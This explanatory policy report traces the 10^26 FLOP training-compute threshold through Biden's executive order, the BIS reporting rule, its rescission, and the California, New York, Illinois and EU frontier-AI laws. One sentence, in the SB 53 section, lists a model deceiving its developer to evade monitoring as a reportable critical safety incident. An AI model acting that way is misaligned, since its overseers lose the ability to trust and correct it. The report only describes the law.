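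Part of the explanation was temporary. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a training run of 10^27 operations would have tied up at least 200,000 that the company needed for customers and experiments. Post-training could improve models with less compute. Epoch expected that advantage to end within about a year, and expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5. The size of GPT-6 Astra's training run fits that forecast, so training compute may now be a better guide to the strongest models than it was in 2025.

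### Reports and restrictions

The 10^26 threshold worked fairly well for identifying companies that a government concerned about advanced AI would want to hear from. The developers known or likely to have crossed it include xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. It worked much less well for identifying particular models. A company that reported only on models above 10^26 would have told the government nothing about GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quite possibly nothing about the first reasoning models, which were among the most important advances of 2024. BIS could have reduced this problem by asking any company that crossed the threshold about its other strong models, which the proposed rule seems to have allowed.

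Mistakes of this kind are tolerable in a reporting rule because they place only a small burden on developers. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer spends a few hundred hours a year on paperwork, by BIS's estimate. A harmless model that serves many languages could easily cross it, since Hooker notes that each additional language tends to take more compute. Heim and Koessler recommend pairing crude measures with light duties for this reason. Ball, one of the threshold's most persistent critics, wrote in Hyperdimensional that it was fine for getting the leading developers to talk to the government, but objected to using it for rules that impose real burdens.

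The same mistakes would do more harm if companies had to delay any model that crossed 10^26 FLOP or get permission to release it. Such a rule would have held up Grok 4 and might have let through GPT-5, which was about as capable. Some companies might also distill or divide a model to avoid a ban, though few would do so to avoid emailing a quarterly report. Later state laws added revenue or cost criteria, which help to spare small companies but don't measure danger any better. A government that wants to restrict models would have to test what each one can do, and could use training compute to decide which to test first.

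## Legal objections and the rescission of January 2025

An executive order can use only powers that the Constitution or Congress has granted. *The AI Executive Order*, a November 2023 note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, therefore predicted debate over whether Biden had the power to compel these reports. His order relied on the Defense Production Act without citing a specific section. Supporters and critics both took the relevant section to be 705, which grants the power to gather information.

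### What section 705 allows

Section 705, headed *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", if the information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

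The Act defines national defense broadly, to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. A 2012 executive order had already given the Commerce Department the power to collect information under the Act, so the department didn't need Biden's order to use it.

BIS has mostly used section 705 for its industry surveys. In February 2022, for example, it finished a study of the supply chains behind information and communications technology. It had last assessed the AI industry in 1994, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI. Each of these surveys described an industry at one point in time, so the request in Biden's order for reports "on an ongoing basis" was new.

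### The case against using the Act

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, raised three objections before a House subcommittee in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argued that the Defense Production Act exists to speed up production for defense, whereas the order demanded confidential documents from companies that might not have a government contract. He also argued that making laws is Congress's job, and that the Act is an emergency power but AI was not an emergency.

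The emergency objection is the weakest of these. Section 705 doesn't mention an emergency, and the Act's statement of purpose covers defense needs in peacetime. Even Title I, which gives the government the much stronger power to make companies put its orders first, does not currently require a declared emergency. A House bill would add that condition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

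Chilson's point about Congress depends on his point about production. The order was lawful only if Congress had already given the president this power, and the dozens of AI bills then pending neither granted nor removed it.

The production objection is more serious. Mehra (2025) bases it on the Act's text in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center. Section 705 gives the president wide discretion to collect information, but only information that helps carry out the Act. The Act's main purpose is to ensure that the country has the goods and services it needs for defense, for example by prioritizing a contract or paying for a new factory. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra thought the reports would be more useful for designing future regulations than for producing anything.

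Mehra supports this with *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Bill Clinton had based on a law about government purchasing. The court required a clear connection, or "nexus", between the order and the purposes of that law, even if the order might have good results.

This argument is strongest against the duty to report safety tests. If a company told the government that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, officials would learn about a danger to the public but little about whether American industry can supply the armed forces. They could reply that homeland security is part of national defense, but they would still have to explain which of the Act's powers the test result helped them use.

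Mehra's brief overstates the mismatch, though. It treats labeling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination as purposes of the reports, but the passages it quotes come from the opening sections of the White House text, which set goals for the whole order. None of the tests listed in section 4.2 was about either subject. Mehra also suggests that Trump could lawfully require developers to evaluate their models and train them to counter attacks by adversaries. That would burden developers more than Biden's order, which required no tests.

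Mehra also thought a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in vague statutory language. Economic significance is hard to show. At $300 an hour, the 5,000 hours a year that BIS expected its rule to take would cost all companies together $1.5 million a year, or $15 million if BIS's estimate was ten times too low. Political significance is easier to show, because a president who could demand regular reports from AI developers could presumably demand them from many other industries too.

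Two conditions in section 705, which neither Chilson nor Mehra uses, might have given a company a better case. The government may use the power only after a "competent authority" has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and only if no responsible agency already has adequate data. BIS had proposed to ask about subjects beyond those listed in its rule, so a company could have argued that nobody had defined the scope. It could also have pointed out that the department's AI Safety Institute was already testing some models. BIS could probably have met both objections by writing narrower questions.

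### The government's answer

The Bureau of Industry and Security defended its authority in the September 2024 proposal by citing the 2003 sentence on industry studies and a finding in the Act that the international competitiveness of American industry affects its ability to support national defense. Other countries were building foundation models into their military systems, so the bureau argued that American defense companies would have to do the same to stay competitive.

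This gives the government a good reason to ask about reliability and security. A contractor that builds a language model into a system for defending military networks needs a model that works under attack and whose weights a foreign government hasn't stolen. If the leading models all failed such tests, American industry would be less able to supply the military. The same argument applies less easily to a test of whether a model can help a terrorist.

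The Institute for Law & AI's memo calls the critics' public arguments "legally dubious", but it also describes the order's use of section 705 as aggressive by historical standards. It cites President George H. W. Bush's 1992 objection to collecting this kind of industrial data in peacetime, which he said would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who owned and worked in businesses. That objection carries less weight now because Congress expressly approved industry studies in 2003.

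The first survey, in January 2024, was probably lawful, since it was much like the surveys BIS had been sending for decades. The quarterly reports were more open to challenge. Section 705 allows the president to require reports and recordkeeping, and it doesn't limit how often. But a Lawfare article argues that Congress intended Title VII, which contains section 705, to play a marginal role, and that using it to govern frontier models goes against that intent. A judge who agreed might have allowed BIS to count chips and companies but not to set up a permanent system for monitoring safety tests.

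No court appears to have ruled on the question. Nobody had sued by July 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and the order was rescinded six months later. The companies that had to report had the clearest right to sue, but the leading ones had already promised to share information about risks, and the three main industry groups that commented on the BIS proposal asked only for changes to it. The order's fiercest opponents were politicians and think tanks. They had nothing to report, so they would have struggled to show a court that the requirement harmed them.

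### Opposition in Congress and the states

Republicans attacked the use of the Act within weeks. At a hearing on December 13, 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it inconsistent because Biden had used the Act for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production, as Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported. By late January, technology lobbyists and conservative activists had joined the campaign against the reporting requirement, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024).

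On February 2, 2024, the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They argued that the Defense Production Act lets a president order materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology. The Utah Attorney General, who led the group, also objected to "mandatory testing", though Biden's order did not require companies to test their models.

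The March hearing at which Chilson testified was titled *White House Overreach on AI* (House Oversight Committee, 2024). The subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, called the use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal". She argued that because AI would not go away, any emergency power the president claimed over it would have no natural end. She also worried that the reports would give foreign spies a list of targets. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told her that the order had turned a law meant to encourage production into one that curtailed innovation.

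Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended the order as a balance between innovation and safety and quoted an earlier witness's remark that "brakes help you drive faster". He didn't address in his opening statement whether the Defense Production Act authorized the reports, so the legal argument came mostly from the order's opponents, at least in that exchange.

In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order, calling it dangerous and saying that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. In his complaints about RAND that September, Senator Ted Cruz raised similar worries about speech and also alleged outside influence. Trump promised repeal too, but when Mehra was writing in January 2025, it was still unclear whether Trump would repeal the whole order or keep some of it.

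### The two January orders

Trump rescinded all of Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, as the Congressional Research Service confirms. The new order also rescinded a long list of Biden's orders on other subjects.

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which refers to Order 14110 as already revoked. People often credit the second order with the rescission, an easy mistake because it is about AI and describes itself as revoking existing AI policies.

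Rescinding Biden's order did not automatically cancel what agencies had already issued under it. Order 14179 therefore told senior White House advisers to work with the agencies to review actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting actions where the law allowed.

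### The duty to report, the proposed rule and the data

The reporting requirement ended when Order 14110 was rescinded. The department no longer had instructions to collect reports, and the order's default thresholds, including 10^26, lost their legal effect. BIS had never issued a final rule, so companies that had answered the 2024 survey had no continuing duty under one.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act and the 2012 order that delegated its powers to the Commerce Department both remained in place after the rescission, so BIS could have sent the same companies another survey the next week. Stopping was a policy choice that neither a court nor a change in the Act had forced.

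The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have formally withdrawn its proposed rule (docket BIS-2024-0047). A February 2026 copy of the notice, on an independent website that tracks federal rules, still listed it as a proposed rule and showed no final version. The proposal was nevertheless dead in practice, because BIS had written it to carry out an order that no longer existed and would have needed a new justification to finish it. On January 20, 2025, Trump also told agencies not to issue any rule until one of his appointees had approved it.

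The government has not publicly explained what happened to the information it had already collected. The confidentiality rule in section 705 still applies to that information, because the rule comes from the statute and didn't end with the order. An official who willfully breaks it can face the same penalties as a company that refuses to report. But section 705 doesn't require the department to return or destroy the answers, and the department may well still have them. They would have lost value quickly, since plans and test results from early 2024 described models that developers soon replaced.

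The dispute over the Act resumed on February 24, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, under which the government might try to force a company to accept a contract. Biden had only asked companies for information, but Rozenshtein noted that Biden's order still made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all.

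Chilson had warned in 2024 that the order would set a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy on their own. Hegseth's threat partly supports his prediction, though it came from an administration whose party had called Biden's milder use of the Act overreach. The order is a precedent only in that a president did this once and no court objected. Rozenshtein also notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the major questions doctrine to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs, so judges might be less willing to accept a future president's broad reading of the Act.

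Congress has shown little interest in narrowing section 705. The House bill of 2026 would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, and would bar the government from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the bill neither authorizes nor forbids regular reports from AI developers.

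### The export rule for model weights

In its last week, the Biden administration used the 10^26 threshold again in an export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), released on January 13 and published on January 15, divided countries into tiers and restricted how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. It also created the first American export control on the weights of general-purpose AI models, covering those trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule allowed for that threshold to change.

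Under the government's proposal, a company above the training compute threshold could have needed a license to send its weights to a data center abroad. This was a much stronger use of the threshold than in Biden's order, which only required the company to tell the government how it protected the weights.

The control covered only closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). American export regulations generally don't apply to software that anyone can obtain freely. A developer could therefore have needed permission to store its weights on its own computers in another country, but not to publish them. The control made sense as a way to stop theft and secret transfers of the most advanced models, but a developer could avoid it by publishing its model's weights.

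The January 20 rescission did not affect this rule, because BIS had issued it under export control law rather than Order 14110. It was also an interim final rule, which can take effect while the agency is still considering comments. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it.

On May 13, two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The department planned to publish a formal notice and a replacement later.

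That took much longer than the announcement suggested. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) links the withdrawn rule to an earlier plan to rescind parts of the diffusion rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes the same draft as a new restriction on chip exports to anywhere in the world. After the withdrawal, the government's regulatory agenda still listed formal rescission of the 2025 rule as unfinished, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*.

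The 10^26 threshold for model weights therefore remained legally in place, but not in use, for at least ten months after the government abandoned it.

### Why the requirement was easy to undo

| Legal form | Use of 10^26 | How a new administration can end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Default threshold for reports | The president signs another order | Rescinded on January 20, 2025 |
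| Proposed rule | Quarterly reports to BIS | The agency stops working on it | No final rule |
| Interim final rule | Export licenses for model weights | The agency issues a new rule | Unenforced from May 2025, with formal rescission still planned in 2026 |
| Statute | None at the federal level | Congress passes a repeal | Not applicable |

No statute or final rule specifically established the reporting requirement. Congress had authorized the president to gather information about industry, but it had never voted to require AI developers to report large training runs, although the Center for AI Policy had urged it to. If Congress had passed such a law, Trump would have needed a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate to repeal it.

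BIS also proposed the rule late, on day 317 of the 448 days that Biden's order was in force. Comments closed on October 11, 2024, which left BIS 101 days to read them, answer the significant ones and finish the rule before Trump took office, a fast schedule for any agency.

Congress might have cancelled the rule even if BIS had finished it before the rescission. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent regulation by simple majority votes, and a new Congress can do this to rules issued in the last months of the old one. In early 2025 this covered rules issued since August 2024, and BIS had not published its proposal until after that. Republicans controlled both houses and had been calling the reports illegal for a year. To finish the rule before the August cutoff, BIS would have had to propose it by about the spring of 2024.

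A final rule that survived Congress would still have needed an administration willing to apply it. An instruction to enforcement staff was enough to stop the diffusion rule in practice. But companies can't be sure an unenforced rule will stay unenforced, and a later president can revive it without starting again. To bring back the reporting requirement, a president would need at least a new order or survey, and the thresholds would have to be set again.

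The Defense Production Act was a weak foundation for a permanent requirement because Congress has to keep renewing it. Most of its powers lapsed between October and November 2025. Section 705 extends the power to obtain information for two years beyond the Act, which might have covered the gap, but a company that didn't want to report would have had one more argument against doing so. The Act's powers were due to expire again on September 30, 2026. The Trump administration was still using it that October to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

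## Where the number went after the order

The 10^26 threshold was already in use elsewhere when Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. California legislators had put it in a bill within five months of the order. The governor vetoed that bill, but laws in California, New York and Illinois now use the same threshold. The European Union set a lower one, and the Trump administration chose a different kind of test.

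| Instrument | Trigger | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Safety plan before training, and no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety practices, and report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 1, 2026 |
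| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as SB 53 | Similar to New York's, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or a decision by regulators | Test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | Duties in force since August 2025 |
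| Executive Order 14409 | Performance on classified capability tests | None; developers take part voluntarily | Issued in June 2026 |

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take safety measures before training a "covered model". The March 2024 version defined this as a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or one likely to perform about as well. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee for a hearing that April, notes that the bill used the same threshold as Biden's reporting requirements.

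That remark shows only that the two numbers matched. The bill's definition of a computing cluster is better evidence of copying. It describes machines "transitively connected" by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Wiener's drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at that phrase and both figures on their own. They left out the order's condition that the machines be in a single data center, but otherwise followed its definition closely. The link from the order to SB 1047 is therefore much easier to establish than the link from RAND's testimony to the order, because the testimony and the order share no wording as distinctive.

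Wiener also gave a reason for the number. The largest models of the time had probably used about 10^25 operations, and tests suggested that they were not yet dangerous but showed warning signs. A model above 10^26 would be larger than any that existed, so it made sense to test it before release. Biden's officials gave a similar reason, and neither explains why danger would begin at 10^26.

SB 1047 attached far heavier duties to the number than the order had. Under the March version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't rule them out, it needed strong security, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Operators of large computing clusters had to check the identity of any customer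 who used enough computing power to train a covered model, whereas the order had dealt only with foreign customers.

The wording about models that "perform about as well" originally compared a model with one trained on more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". That would have fixed the standard at the ability of a 2024 model, so the compute needed to meet it would have fallen as algorithms improved. If that compute halved every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model trained with 10^25 operations would have met the standard by about the autumn of 2026. But the committee described "in 2024" as leftover language that Wiener had agreed to remove. Without the year, the standard would presumably have risen as the field advanced.

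A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could tell what the definition covered and that any such threshold would be obsolete within a year. Committee staff partly agreed, and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. By June the bill no longer included the comparison. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a new definition, which covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, or if a developer made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

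### The cost test and fine-tuning

The cost test was meant to reassure start-ups. In 2024 it probably excluded very little, because published estimates put the cost of 10^26 operations at around $100 million and market rental prices suggested a much higher figure. Its effect would have grown as computing got cheaper. On rented H100s, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, so the cost falls below $100 million when the rental price is under $1.43 per chip-hour. The average market price in January 2026 was $2.82. If newer chips brought the cost of 10^26 operations down to $50 million, a developer could use twice that many operations before the bill applied.

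From 2027, a new state agency could have changed the compute threshold by regulation, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. Assembly staff pointed out that if models trained with 10^26 operations turned out to be dangerous but cost less than $100 million, the agency would have no power to cover them. They also considered that models of that size might prove harmless, and that the agency might waste time on them while developers were training models a thousand times larger.

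The fine-tuning threshold was harder to defend. If someone fine-tuned a model using less compute than the threshold, the original developer remained responsible for the result. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared leaked figures for GPT-4's training, 13 trillion tokens, with OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one 65-millionth of the original training text. A developer would therefore have been responsible for changes that took anywhere from almost no compute to nearly a third of the original threshold, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range.

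### The veto

The legislature passed the bill. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces the text, which includes both the 10^26 threshold and the cost test. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using the model in a risky setting.

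Newsom's first point is the familiar objection to using compute as a proxy for danger. It was a fair criticism of a bill that could stop a company from training or releasing a model. But a year later he signed a law that uses the same number and also leaves out smaller models. The law differs from the bill mainly in the duties it imposes.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, to study the subject. Their June 2025 report advised against relying on any single threshold. It also recommended that governments be able to change both the numbers and what they measure as the technology develops.

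### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept 10^26 and dropped the cost test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from July of that year, names SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the expert report as its inspirations, and notes that the threshold matched SB 1047's. By then Biden's order had been gone for six months. The number reached SB 53 through the vetoed bill, and the new bill's supporters no longer needed the order to justify it. (The analysis gives the threshold as a number of operations per second, the same slip that the Associated Press made. The bill itself has the right unit.)

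The July version used the threshold differently from the final law. It defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and applied its duties to that developer's foundation models, including smaller ones. A developer could exclude models that posed no serious risk, but it had to explain how it identified them.

This was a sensible way to use a crude measure, because training compute had turned out to be better at identifying the leading companies than at identifying their most capable models. Under the July version, a company that crossed the threshold once would have had to publish risk assessments even for a strong reasoning model trained with a third as much compute. In September, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections, partly by excluding foundation models below the threshold. GPT-5 may be one of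 these models, according to Epoch AI's rough estimates.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the other changes. Legislators removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised a new revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. They also took away the attorney general's power to update the definition. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026.

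California's SB 53 sets separate duties for two tiers of developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

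All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

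Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When developers release a model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state keeps these summaries confidential.

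The drafters settled some questions that Biden's order had left open. The total counts pre-training together with later training, which the Commerce Department's proposed rule had left unclear. Later training includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a small company doesn't become one by fine-tuning someone else's enormous published model.

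### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a law closer to SB 1047. The State Senate text defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or one distilled from such a model. The law's duties applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

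New York's clause treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, whatever its size, so nobody had to decide how much of the teacher's compute to attribute to the student. Because of the spending tests, the clause would have applied to small models from big companies, but not to a start-up that distilled a model for $10 million and had spent little else.

Legislators then replaced the whole text in early 2026 with one based on California's. The new version leaves out distilled models, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, and replaces the spending tests with the $500 million revenue test. Its current definition of a frontier model, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, is the same as California's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business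 Law Section 1424* (2026), which the site last checked in November.

The duties are mostly the same too, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter in several ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days. Large frontier developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, naming their owners and three contact people, and pay a share of the office's costs. The law exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities.

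The fines apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company with a model above 10^26 FLOP must report an incident within 72 hours, but the law sets no fine if it fails to report.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modeled in significant part on the California and New York laws, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's. The version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same 10^26 threshold, rule for counting later training and $500 million revenue test.

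Illinois also brought back audits, which California had dropped. Under the senate's version, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

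An audit of this kind mainly checks whether a company has done what it promised, and doesn't establish that a model is safe. Still, requiring one goes further than the other two laws, which largely leave the state to take a company's word that it has kept its promises.

Illinois requires large developers to file disclosure statements from January 1, 2027, and gives all frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. That deadline matches New York's and is much shorter than California's, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

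A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would protect developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and met other conditions. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a compute cost of more than $100 million. SB 1047 limited the number of companies it regulated by requiring a model to meet both tests, but the Illinois bill requires only one, which would let more companies claim the protection.

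### How the three laws work together

These laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

A start-up with $200 million in revenue that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and releases it in February 2027 has to publish the short report and disclose serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework or an audit. If its revenue passes $500 million that year, it becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028, and under the Illinois senate's text its first audit duty starts about the end of March. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations has no duties under any of the three laws, however capable that model is.

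The revenue test now provides much of the protection for small companies that the compute threshold used to provide. In 2023 and 2024, no known model had reached 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold exempted every developer, including small ones. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, Grok 3 had passed it, and Wiener's original reason, that such a model would be larger than any yet trained, no longer applied. To cover only the next generation of models, a lawmaker in 2025 would have needed a threshold of at least 10^27.

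There is a reasonable case for keeping 10^26 anyway. Companies already knew the number, and the duties are light enough that covering some harmless models does little damage. The three states also avoided setting different thresholds, which would have given companies more to argue about without benefiting the public. But these are reasons to use a familiar number, and none depends on what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do.

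### What the states left behind

Biden's order had three thresholds, but the state laws include only the general one. SB 1047 kept the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second, but SB 53 and the laws based on it don't mention clusters. Those laws also have no lower threshold for biology. They cover only foundation models trained on broad data and suited to many tasks, so a model trained only on protein sequences wouldn't be covered even if its training used 10^27 operations.

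The three state laws also omit the order's requirement that a company tell the government about a training run above the threshold while still planning it. A company can train a model with 10^27 operations in secret as long as it doesn't release the model and no serious incident occurs. The nearest equivalent is the regular summary of risks from internal use, which only large developers must send and which covers what a model might do rather than how much compute was used to train it.

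The New York and Illinois disclosure statements will give officials a list of large frontier developers. New York's law requires its statement to include names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not training compute. Outsiders will still have to estimate whether a particular model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

The public learns more under the state laws than it would have under the order. Reports to the Commerce Department were confidential, while the state laws make large developers publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

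### Who can change the number

The threshold became harder to update as it moved from Biden's order into California law. The order let the Secretary of Commerce replace it at any time. SB 1047 would have given that power to a state agency from 2027, and the July version of SB 53 would have given it to the attorney general. Under the final version of SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change, and the legislature has to pass it.

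The department must make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, and repeat them every year. New York's new office must report yearly from January 2028 and include any updates it recommends to the law. The Illinois senate's version would require a report by January 2029. If all three states decide that 10^26 is wrong, each will have to amend its own statute, and their thresholds may differ for a while.

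California also asks its department to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on the first two criteria and fairly well on the third, at least if officials can inspect data center records. A test based on a model's abilities does badly on the first. These criteria therefore favor keeping some kind of compute threshold, though the law allows the department to recommend something else.

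### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category despite its training compute.

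Regulators can also add models below the threshold. They may consider other factors, including the number of parameters, the amount of data, energy use, test results and how many businesses use the model, according to California's expert group, as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A scientific panel can also alert them to a risky model below the threshold. The American state laws have no such route, so a model at 9 × 10^25 operations is outside them no matter what anyone discovers about it.

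A tenfold difference in the threshold greatly changes which models are covered. By Epoch AI's estimates, all eight of the well-known models from 2023 to 2025 compared earlier are above 10^25 FLOP, but only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26.

The EU's lower threshold is also much cheaper to reach. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would have cost roughly $20 million at average market prices in January 2026. A cluster of 16,000 H100s could finish it in under three weeks. Many more companies can afford that than a run ten times the size, so the EU's rules can cover companies that fall below both the compute and revenue thresholds in the state laws.

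Improvements in algorithms favor the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months, the EU's threshold is now close to the level of ability that Biden's order was meant to catch, while the American threshold of 10^26 is well above it. But a government concerned mostly with new dangers has less reason to lower its threshold as algorithms improve.

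The choice of duties also matters more at the EU's lower threshold, because 10^25 FLOP covers a good many ordinary commercial models. The EU requires their developers to assess and reduce risks, which takes more work than reporting to the Commerce Department by email every quarter. The developer's right to contest the presumption should help if regulators decide such cases quickly.

### Federal policy in 2026

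Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, told officials to define a "covered frontier model" by its abilities in cyber operations, not by a compute threshold. Officials identify such models through classified tests, and developers take part voluntarily.

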